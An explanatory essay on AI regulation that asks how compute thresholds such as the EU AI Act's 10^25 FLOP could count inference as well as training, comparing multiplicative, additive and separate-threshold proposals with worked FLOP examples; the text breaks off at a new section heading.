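# Combining training and inference compute in one regulatory threshold for AI

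## What do compute thresholds count, and why might deployment matter?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which the developer of an artificial intelligence model takes on extra legal duties. Depending on the law, these may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous capabilities, publishing safety information or protecting the model against theft. Existing thresholds count the computation used to train a model but leave out inference after release, which is the computation used to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. Many recent models give better answers when they run for longer, so a model below the threshold can sometimes perform as well as one above it. Some researchers have therefore proposed a single threshold that counts both training and inference.

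Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count is a total, which the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares to the distance a car has covered. A chip's data sheet lists its speed, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Real training runs typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. At 40 percent, 10,000 A100s would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

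Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10^26. Both figures count training compute. They differ by one order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten; 2 OOM is a factor of 100. The European figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

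### Two estimates

A large language model is a network built out of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer runs it through the network in what engineers call a forward pass, and each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. So:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

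The word "active" is there because some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token.

Training includes the same forward pass. A backward pass follows, which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction comes out a little better, and it costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two operations plus four makes six:

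training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave both estimates, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same reasoning to tabulate the training compute of well-known models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, still starts from the factors 2 and 6.

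Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Training: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Inference: 2 × 405 billion ≈ 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token

The model is therefore at nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one. Erben and colleagues compared the simple training figure with a detailed calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats the European Commission's example of a much smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula gives the same number, which is less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

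If we divide one estimate by the other, the parameter count cancels, and a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times its training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens, summed over all users. A popular model's total compute in service can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A single answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, or one part in 47 billion of the training compute. "Inference compute" can mean either the total over all users or the compute for a single answer. The total partly reflects how widely people use a model, while how well the model does on a hard problem depends on the compute used for that problem.

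The factor of 2 omits the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* drops this term because it stays small until the text length approaches twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). For a width of 16,000, the omitted compute would equal the counted compute at about 190,000 tokens. The omission hardly affects ordinary training, where most texts are much shorter. But the estimate can fall well below the actual compute for a model that writes very long working before it answers, which is the case at issue here.

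### Why regulators chose training compute

Thresholds count training compute mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws in which a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks. Erben and colleagues describe the link to average performance over many tasks as weak but usable, and the link to any single task as unreliable. Heim and Koessler accordingly treat a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, with safeguards chosen based on what that study finds.

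Before a training run begins, a developer can also work out how much compute it will use from the model's size and the amount of data. The developer knows the total before release, but nobody can measure the model's abilities until the model exists.

Outsiders can also check the number. Besides using the formula above, they can estimate it from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of 2. A cloud company that rents out the chips already has much of the hardware data and does not need to see the model itself. Developers also have a reason not to cut training compute just to stay under the threshold, because doing so will generally give them a weaker model, at least with the same methods.

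Finally, compute costs money, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. But 10^25 FLOP costs less than one might think, roughly $7 million according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues.

### Spending more at the point of use

A developer or a user can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters by using more compute on each task. The argument about cheating is based on the false assumption that compute can improve performance only through training.

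One way is to let the model write more before it answers. A reasoning model is trained to write long intermediate working, in which it tries approaches and checks them, before it gives its answer. Each token of working takes as much compute as a token of the answer, so if Llama 3.1 405B wrote 50,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the task would take 50 times as much compute.

Another method is to run the same problem many times and keep the best or most common result. A hundred attempts use a hundred times as much compute as one. The increases from the two methods multiply, so a hundred attempts at 50,000 tokens each use 5,000 times the original compute. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check which answers are right, for example by running a computer program's tests.

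Search is more selective. The system explores partial solutions, uses the model to judge which look promising, and develops those further. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research centre GovAI, Toby Ord (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. When its network picked moves without any search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, which called on the network thousands of times, the rating was 5,185. With that gap, the network alone would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games. The result shows that the effect of search can be very large, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the effect for language models.

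Epoch AI, a research group, compares OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. o1-high's extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, so it would add little to the total counted toward a threshold. But o1-high also used more inference compute, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from inference.

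Developers also use all these techniques during training, for instance to generate worked solutions for the next model to learn from. Ord counts that inference as training compute, and Erben and colleagues would count it when it forms part of the training procedure. The thresholds do not count deployment compute, which is inference after the developer has released the model or put it to use.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

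Ord worries that, because of this gap, a regulator would examine a model trained with 10^27 FLOP but never hear of one that performs equally well with far less training compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, might match it if given 10,000 times more inference compute.

The figure is an illustration, and Ord does not derive it step by step. Elsewhere in the report, he cites an Epoch AI analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the claim that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training). A ten-thousandfold increase in inference is four tenfold increases, so at the lower rate it is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by 3^4, or 81, and the small model performs like one of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At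 the higher rate it performs like one of 10^28. Ord's 10^27 falls between the two and treats four orders of magnitude of inference as equivalent to three of training. This range makes it harder to draft a law, because at the lower rate the boosted model matches one that would cross the European threshold but not the Californian one, while at the higher rate it matches one that would cross both.

Using 10,000 times more inference compute on every user's requests would be ruinously expensive, because the same chips could serve only one ten-thousandth as many requests. Ord is concerned that somebody will do it for just a few important tasks, perhaps with a factor of 100,000. A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would have used about 10^24 FLOP in training. If its usual answer is 1,000 tokens long, each answer takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 times that is 1.4 × 10^18.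 One A100 at peak speed could do that in an hour and a quarter. A person who wants help with a single dangerous project, and doesn't need to serve millions of users, could easily afford it.

The extra compute might not improve performance. Ord's own main caveat is that current techniques often hit a plateau, past which more inference no longer raises a given model's score. For many techniques, he places it after "a few orders of magnitude", which is close to the four that his example needs. If the small model levels off after two, the remaining factor of 100 adds nothing and its performance never gets near the 10^27 level.

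Ord replies that developers keep finding ways to push the plateau back. He cites OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, which could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two models are different, and o3 could have been better for reasons other than the inference compute it used. A single model that kept improving across all four orders of magnitude would be stronger evidence. The comparison does show that a company was willing and able to run a model at that scale.

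Ord does not want to scrap training thresholds either. Large models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that have had a great deal of training. Erben and colleagues are more cautious about counting inference compute. They consider inference by downstream users outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, but accept that combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts.

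Simply adding training and inference FLOP together would not catch Ord's model. Its boosted answer uses 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of its training compute, so the total would barely rise above 10^24, while performance might match that of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Up to some limit, an operation during inference can apparently improve performance far more than one during training. A combined formula therefore needs a rate for converting inference compute into equivalent training compute.

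## What combined formulas have been proposed?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no duty that depends on inference compute in the EU's AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order or Britain's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. The existing combined formulas are researchers' suggestions, and most take up a paragraph or two of a paper on a broader topic. Some multiply training compute by a factor that grows with inference, and others add training and inference compute. A few researchers would rather keep the two measures separate, which avoids having to decide how much inference compute is equivalent to a given amount of training compute.

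### Multiplying

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of his GovAI report, gives a rule of thumb with a number in it:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

His example was a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and using 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model counts as if it had been trained with 10^26.8, or about 6.3 × 10^26, FLOP. That is a bit below the 10^27 he mentions, which would need a rate of 0.75.

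Adding orders of magnitude is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves, so we can also write the rule without logarithms:

training-equivalent compute = C_tr × (I / I0)^k

C_tr is the training compute and I is the inference compute used on one task. I0 is the baseline, the ordinary amount of inference compute above which the formula starts counting it. The exponent k is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one extra order of magnitude of inference compute replaces at equal performance. If k is 0.7, using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 10^0.7, or about five, times as much training compute. A regulator would compare the result with the threshold already in the law.

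Ord offers his rule as a way to estimate what a model can do, and warns against relying on it too heavily. The gain from extra inference compute depends on the task. A user can also use a thousand times more inference compute on one hard problem and nothing extra on the next, but can't adjust training compute in this way.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, turn the same idea into a legal test. They consider four ways to make a model more capable without much more counted training compute: fine-tuning it, training it with the help of an existing model, enlarging an existing model, and running it for longer. Only the last needs no further training, as Ansari points out. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. For the other three methods, they would estimate how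 much training compute each saves and count that saving toward the threshold. For inference, this means converting compute above a "compute-optimal" level into the extra training compute it is worth, and treating the threshold as crossed if that would take the model over it. Otherwise, they argue, a developer could avoid the duties by shifting compute from training to inference and still have an equally capable system.

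Their baseline comes from compute-optimal training. With a fixed training budget, a developer can build a large model and train it on less data, or a smaller model and train it on more. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest error, and it works out at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, the usual estimate of training compute becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of training compute, and so does the cost of running the model:

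compute-optimal inference per token = 2N = 2 × √(C_tr / 120)

A training budget of 10^24 FLOP gives a model of 91 billion parameters that uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Pistillo and Villalobos round the FLOP per token to 10^11.

They give ranges rather than a single exchange rate. Raising inference compute 2 to 3 OOM above the baseline saves about 2 OOM of training compute, after which most capabilities plateau. Gains continue for longer in mathematics and coding, where 5 to 6 OOM of inference saves 3 to 4 OOM of training. These ranges correspond to k between 0.67 and 1 in general, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for mathematics and coding. They acknowledge that the figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

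Pistillo and Villalobos also see two practical problems. Every request to a boosted model costs more, so developers may find it uneconomical to avoid the threshold this way. And if mathematics and coding warrant up to 4 orders of magnitude of credit, a regulator would have to monitor models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, of which there were already hundreds at the end of 2024.

A third version comes from a theoretical paper about how models reason. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest a weighted sum of logarithms:

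C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

In this formula, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. The paper gives no values for a or b and describes the formula as straightforward but imperfect. It argues that developers can trade training compute against inference compute, so a measure that leaves out inference will lead policymakers to underestimate some models. The logarithms fit the experiments the paper reviews, in which accuracy rises by roughly equal steps each time a developer multiplies training or inference compute by the same factor.

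### One rule with different baselines

Despite appearances, the weighted sum of logarithms is the multiplicative rule again. Suppose a law sets a limit L on the score:

a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf) ≥ L

Divide by a:

log(C_tr) + (b/a) log(C_inf) ≥ L/a

Then undo the logarithms:

C_tr × C_inf^(b/a) ≥ 10^(L/a)

So k is b/a, and the limit on the right now includes the baseline. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling a, b and L together changes nothing.

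For example, suppose a is 1, b is 0.7, and an ordinary task takes 10^14 FLOP. A model trained at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP that does ordinary tasks scores 25 + 0.7 × 14 = 34.8, which becomes the limit. Ord's boosted model, with 10^24 FLOP of training and 10^18 per task, scores 24 + 0.7 × 18 = 36.6, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude over the limit. The multiplicative formula gives 10^26.8 against a threshold of 10^25, also 1.8 orders of magnitude over.

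The baselines matter in two situations. One is when a model uses less inference than usual. Under the formula from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, but run on a tenth of the ordinary inference would score as if it had only 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and would no longer be regulated. A developer could cause this by releasing a large model with a short limit on its answers, which somebody else could later remove. Pistillo and Villalobos count only inference above the baseline, so their rule can extend regulation to more models but never exempt one for using little inference. This seems clearly better for a safety law, and a law could get the same effect from the logarithmic version by setting a minimum value for C_inf.

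The other difference is easier to miss. In the example above the baseline was the same for every model, but the compute-optimal baseline rises with the square root of training compute. If we put that into the multiplicative formula, some of the training compute cancels:

C_tr × (I / √C_tr)^k = C_tr^(1 − k/2) × I^k

(I have left out a constant.) The ratio of the exponents is now k / (1 − k/2), which is about 1.08 for a k of 0.7. It changes because smaller models use less compute per token. A compute-optimal model with a hundredth of the training compute needs only a tenth as much compute per token, so it can generate ten times as many tokens with the same number of FLOP. The meaning of an exchange rate of 0.7 therefore depends on whether inference is measured in FLOP or in multiples of each model's own baseline. Anyone who measures k has to report which unit they used, and a law that confused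 the two would be least accurate for small models.

### The example with 10^15 FLOP

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rule with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They put its compute-optimal inference at 10^11 FLOP, but the developer uses 10^15 FLOP for inference. They call this an excess of 3 orders of magnitude and equate it to about 2 orders of magnitude of training, which brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold.

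An increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM). The discrepancy looks like a slip, since a few pages earlier the paper correctly describes the step from 10^11 to 10^14 as 3 OOM. The model crosses the 10^25 threshold either way. If general capabilities plateau after 2 to 3 OOM of additional inference compute, the fourth adds nothing and the credit stays at about 2 OOM of training compute. If there is no plateau and k is 0.7, 4 OOM of inference compute is worth 2.8 OOM of training compute, and the total is 6.3 × 10^26. The paper calls the example "purely illustrative".

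The baseline is a much bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as compute per request, but 10^11 FLOP is roughly what this model uses to produce a single token. At 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 10^15 FLOP is enough for about 5,500 tokens, or 4,000 words. Ordinary long answers reach that length, and a reasoning model can easily write that much working before it answers. Even a 1,000-token reply uses 3 OOM more compute than one token, which is enough for the full 2 OOM of credit.

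Taken literally, the rule would cover a large part of the field. With a k of 0.7, an answer of 1,000 tokens multiplies the training compute by 1,000^0.7, or 126. Any compute-optimal model trained with more than about 8 × 10^22 FLOP would therefore cross the European threshold as soon as it wrote a page or two of text. This can't be the intended result, because the multiplier is supposed to account for unusual amounts of inference.

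Fixing the rule requires putting both amounts in the same unit. Suppose an ordinary request to this model takes 1,000 tokens. The baseline is then 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10^15 FLOP is 5.5 times as much, or 0.74 OOM. With the same k, that multiplies the training compute by 3.3, so the model counts as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 27 times the baseline, or 27,000 tokens per request. A real excess of 4 OOM would require 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP on one request, close to the amount in Ord's scenario.

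The rule also needs a ceiling. Without one, a developer who ran a model far past its plateau would pile up training-equivalent compute while the model got no better. With both changes, the formula keeps its shape:

training-equivalent compute = C_tr × (I / I0)^k, with I no lower than I0 and no higher than the plateau

This version shows how much the result depends on the baseline. I chose 1,000 tokens as a round number, but someone who considers long reasoning normal might choose 10,000. With k at 0.7, that change alone would cut the training-equivalent compute of every boosted model still below its plateau by a factor of five. Two regulators who agreed on the exchange rate could therefore still disagree about which models to regulate.

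### Adding

A plain sum looks simpler:

total compute = C_tr + w × C_inf

Here w is the weight on each inference operation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes the version in which w is 1.

That 2025 paper suggests counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model, because using a lot of compute is a fairly reliable way to improve capabilities in many domains. Since closed models run in the cloud, cloud companies could watch for customers whose inference compute on a model exceeds its training compute by some amount, and report them unless a trusted party was doing the work. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive than today's thresholds, since someone would have to find out what the compute was for. The approach would also fail if dangerous capabilities did not require unusual amounts of compute.

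Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use a similar sum to study how a developer should divide a lifetime budget. They count 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each inference token. They warn that even for this purpose, three inference tokens do not cost the same as one training token. Chips often do less useful work per second during inference, and developers can run a finished model at lower numerical precision.

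Adding inference compute to training compute with a weight of 1 measures capability poorly, whether we sum inference over all users or count it per task. If we sum it over all users, the compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold after serving about 49 trillion tokens, although its answers would be no better than at release. If we count it per task, inference barely changes the total, even for Ord's boosted model.

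So w would have to be enormous, and the multiplicative rule lets us work out how large. Along an equal-performance curve, which joins all the pairs of training and inference compute that reach the same score, a 1 percent rise in inference makes up for a fall of k percent in training. For a model with 10^24 FLOP of training and 10^14 per task, 1 percent of the inference is 10^12 FLOP and 0.7 percent of the training is 7 × 10^21. Each inference operation is therefore worth 7 × 10^9 training operations. In general:

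local weight = k × C_tr / C_inf

For a model with 10^26 FLOP of training and 10^15 FLOP of inference per task, the weight is 7 × 10^10, ten times as much. A constant w therefore can't be right for both models, or even for one model as its inference grows. The table uses the model with 10^24 FLOP of training, a baseline of 10^14 FLOP per task and a k of 0.7. It ignores any plateau and counts only inference above the baseline.

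| Inference per task (FLOP) | Multiplicative rule | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 7 × 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^27 |

At ten times the baseline, the weighted sum is about 1.5 times the multiplicative result, and at 10,000 times the baseline it is 11 times the multiplicative result. For the bigger model, the same weight makes the sum too low. Ten times more inference would increase its total by 63 percent, while the multiplicative rule would multiply it by five.

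A weighted sum also allows inference compute to replace training compute altogether. With a w of 7 × 10^9, a tiny model trained with 10^20 FLOP would cross the European threshold if it used about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per task. Under the multiplicative rule, it would need 14 million times the baseline inference compute, and a model that small would almost certainly stop improving long before that point.

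### Keeping the two numbers apart

Ord suggests that the law keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models in general and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from large amounts of inference. This proposal doesn't use his rule of thumb. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 has the same effect as multiplying the model's training compute by 100. At a k of 0.7, this assumes that somebody will run the model with about 720 times the baseline inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly suggest a threshold ten times lower for models trained with the help of an existing model.

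This approach is attractive because nobody has to measure inference. The developer knows before release whether it has trained the model to reason at length, and the answer doesn't change with each user. Ord accepts that the approach would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. It is hard to say how much of this training should count, especially since it can take very little data or compute, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note. Users can also increase inference without this training, by running any model a thousand times and keeping the best result.

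The distinction between reasoning models and other models may also be losing its use. Ansari found in May 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported the tokens their models use for reasoning separately. If nearly every leading model is a reasoning model, the proposal would in effect cut the threshold to 10^24 for nearly all of them.

Ord mentions that regulators could instead judge models by how well they do on tests of dangerous capabilities, with a generous inference budget during the tests. This needs no exchange rate between training and inference compute, but it gives up the main convenience of compute, which is that developers can calculate it before the model exists.

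Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes prohibitions rather than triggers for extra duties. One caps all the compute that goes into any single output of a model at 10^27 FLOP. The other caps speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 320,000 A100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre calls compute a very imperfect proxy for capability, but considers it suitable for a hard backstop because inspectors can measure and verify it.

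The cap on a single output applies to a simple sum of training and inference compute. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "Output Compute" as all computation that could have affected the output, including the inference that produced it, the training of the model, and the training of any larger model that supplied its data. Each operation has a weight of 1, so for most outputs inference makes no visible difference to the total.

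The appendices of Keep the Future Human describe the same cap as 10^27 FLOP of training and apply only the speed limit to inference. The two wordings would rarely give different results. They would differ for a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP that ran at the maximum speed for eleven and a half days on one problem, bringing its total to 10^27 FLOP. The model would have to stop at that point under the chapter's wording, but not under the appendices'.

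Separate caps don't account for any trade-off between training and inference compute. A model slightly over the training limit is illegal even if it hardly runs and performs worse than a legal model just under both limits. A limit on speed also doesn't cap the total compute per task. Somebody who ran Ord's small model for an hour at just under 10^18 FLOP per second would use about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than ten million times an ordinary task, without having to report anything. This may not matter much for a ban on the very largest systems, but the caps would miss small models with large inference budgets, the case that started the discussion.

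In *Beyond Compute*, Watson proposes scoring a model from 0 to 10 on thirteen factors, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Training compute has a weight of 7 percent and inference compute 9 percent, with the rest going to factors such as autonomy, deceptiveness and whether the model is open-source. A model that scored 10 on both kinds of compute and 0 on everything else would get 1.6 out of 10 overall. This is closer to a general risk assessment than to a compute threshold, and it implies no particular exchange rate between training and inference compute because it has no rule for converting FLOP into points.

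### Whether inference belongs in a developer's threshold

In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues, by contrast, leave downstream inference out of developers' thresholds because they expect people other than the developer to adopt techniques such as search and repeated attempts. They think a unified measure could be useful in some contexts, but they don't describe one. Outside experts wrote the study, and the European Commission has not adopted their views.

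Erben and colleagues' position makes more sense given that they want a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They point out that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, so the Commission could still deal with a small model that became dangerous with enough inference. But someone would have to notice the model first, and a threshold exists partly so that regulators don't have to rely on that.

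Ord has a related objection to any combined threshold. He writes that the present system aims to "regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Training compute is a property of the model, but inference compute depends on who is using it and for what, so the same model could move above or below the threshold as its use changes.

How far these objections apply depends on who decides how long the model runs. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else runs it 10,000 times on one problem, the developer neither chose that inference nor knows about it. But calling inference "downstream" seems wrong when the developer trains the model to reason at length, runs it on its own servers and sells the result. Google, for instance, lets customers choose between four levels of thinking for its Gemini 3 models, according to Ansari, so the company sets the range.

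A combined formula could also meet Ord's objection by using an amount of inference that depends only on the model, such as the most it can use before its performance plateaus. That amount would be the same for every user, but developers could measure it only by running the finished model, so they would no longer know before training whether the threshold applied.

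## Which deployment compute would be counted, and who could measure it?

A combined formula needs to define which inference it counts. The same model can have very different inference compute depending on whether the law counts a token, a request, a finished task or everything the model does in a day. The table shows the range for a model with 10^11 active parameters. The task in the table is done by an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly, with each call building on the results of the last.

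| Unit | Example | Inference compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One word or piece of a word | 2 × 10^11 |
| Request | 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^14 |
| Task | An agent's 50 requests, with 20,000 new tokens each | 2 × 10^17 |
| All users | 10^12 tokens in a day | 2 × 10^23 |

### One use or all of them

Compute per token stays nearly the same however many tokens a model generates, so a formula based on it would miss small models with large inference budgets. Developers can also reduce compute per token without making the model worse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several ways, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

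Compute per request rises when a model reasons for longer, but a request is only one exchange with the provider's servers and can contain any amount of work. Someone who wants a hundred attempts at a problem can send a hundred ordinary requests, none of which will stand out. A threshold for single requests would also encourage developers to break long jobs into short calls, which lowers the compute per request without changing the result.

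Compute per task covers everything that went into a result, so it fits Ord's scenario best. It should include discarded attempts. If a user runs a model a hundred times and keeps one answer, the other 99 attempts made it possible to pick a good one. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) similarly object to rules that let developers ignore discarded branches of their development work, because developers could then leave out much of that work.

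Outside a test, it is unclear where one task ends and the next begins. A week that a programmer spends building software with an agent could count as one task or two hundred. Under the multiplicative rule with a k of 0.7, that choice could change the training-equivalent compute by a factor of about 40. A law could avoid this problem by defining the inference term through benchmark tests, where each question is a task.

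Total deployment compute across all users depends on how popular the model is. The model in the table uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^25 FLOP after 50 days, or after 25 days with twice as many customers, even though its capabilities have not changed.

Real models reach such totals quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. By 4 December, other software had sent and received 100 trillion tokens through the model's interface, or API, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). If the model had 10^11 active parameters, an illustrative figure, that would be up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 16 days, twice the European threshold. Traffic also grows for reasons unrelated to any one model's abilities. Direct API use of Alphabet's models rose from 10 billion tokens a minute to more than 16 billion in one quarter, according to the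 company's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). At the same illustrative model size, that would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

The total does have its uses. Epoch AI puts it into a simple model of how much work AI systems can do:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here T is training compute and I is inference compute summed over all copies of the model. One order of magnitude of training compute replaces c orders of magnitude of inference compute, and Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If inference compute doubles, a company can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If training compute doubles as well, each copy becomes more efficient and output rises fourfold. The formula measures the quantity of work, so it doesn't reflect that a million copies each translating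 a document are no better at a hard proof than one copy. But it looks so much like the multiplicative rule that someone could easily put the total inference compute for all users into that rule by mistake. With k at 0.7, a model that doubled its customers would then count as if it had 1.6 times as much training compute.

Reach can itself be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions cyberattacks, market manipulation and personalised disinformation as harms that many copies running in parallel could make worse. But a regulator can deal with reach separately, for instance by counting users. Another report in the same collection as the study by Erben and colleagues discusses reach as a criterion for systemic risk. A measure of capability should count parallel copies together only when they work toward the same result, such as finding one software flaw, and not when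 they answer unrelated questions from different customers.

### Typical use, the top setting and the plateau

Even if the law counts compute per task, somebody has to choose what amount to count, because a user can run the same model on the same problem for 1,000 tokens or 10 million. The law could count the amount people typically use, the amount used at the provider's highest setting, or the amount at which scores plateau.

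Measuring typical use obscures the rare heavy use that worries Ord. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tasks use the baseline amount of compute and one uses 10,000 times as much. The median is the baseline, so using it in the formula would leave the training compute unchanged. The mean is 11 times the baseline, which at a k of 0.7 multiplies the training compute by 5.4. For the one heavy user the multiplier is 631, provided the model hasn't reached its plateau. Typical use is also unknown until after release, and it changes with the customers. If a million people started asking the model for recipes, the average would fall and the model might no longer be regulated, although the heavy user could still do everything as before.

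The provider chooses a model's highest thinking level, so it knows that level at release. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the model had four thinking levels at launch. But at the top level, a model might write 2,000 tokens about an easy problem and 60,000 about a hard one, so the law would still need a way to convert a level into an amount of compute.

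The context window, the most text a model can handle at once, is a hard limit on a single pass, but a bad one for this purpose. Gemini 4 Neon's window is a million tokens, or 1,000 times a baseline of 1,000 tokens. At a k of 0.7, that ratio would multiply the model's training compute by 126, even though customers may fill most of the window with documents for it to read.

It would be better to measure inference compute by running every model on the same prompts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests measuring the compute for a single inference on a given set of prompts and considering it alongside training compute. It also warns that this may be impractical, partly because developers rarely publish the necessary data and partly because researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability than they do for training compute. The lack of data now looks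 easier to fix, since providers count reasoning tokens on each request. A developer could run the prompts at its top reasoning setting and report the average before release, but the reported number would be out of date if the developer launched with a low top setting and raised it a month later.

The top setting also leaves out compute that users add themselves, such as through repeated attempts. A plateau test can include it, because testers keep adding attempts and longer reasoning until the score stops rising. Epoch AI notes that trade-offs between training and inference typically span only a few orders of magnitude, even when developers combine several methods, so testers would not have to search indefinitely. The search would also use little compute compared with training. For the earlier model of 70 billion parameters, whose ordinary answer uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, a test of 500 questions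 at 10,000 times that amount per question would use 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^24 used in training.

The harder problem is that where performance plateaus depends on the method and the test as well as the model. Choosing the most common of many answers may stop improving results long before a search with a reliable checker does, and someone may invent a better method after the model is released. Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators revisit their standards regularly, for example every three or six months, which seems about right for a plateau estimate.

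Before training, a developer knows only the planned compute per token and perhaps the planned top setting. The developer can measure the plateau only once the model exists, but can do so before release.

### Inference inside training

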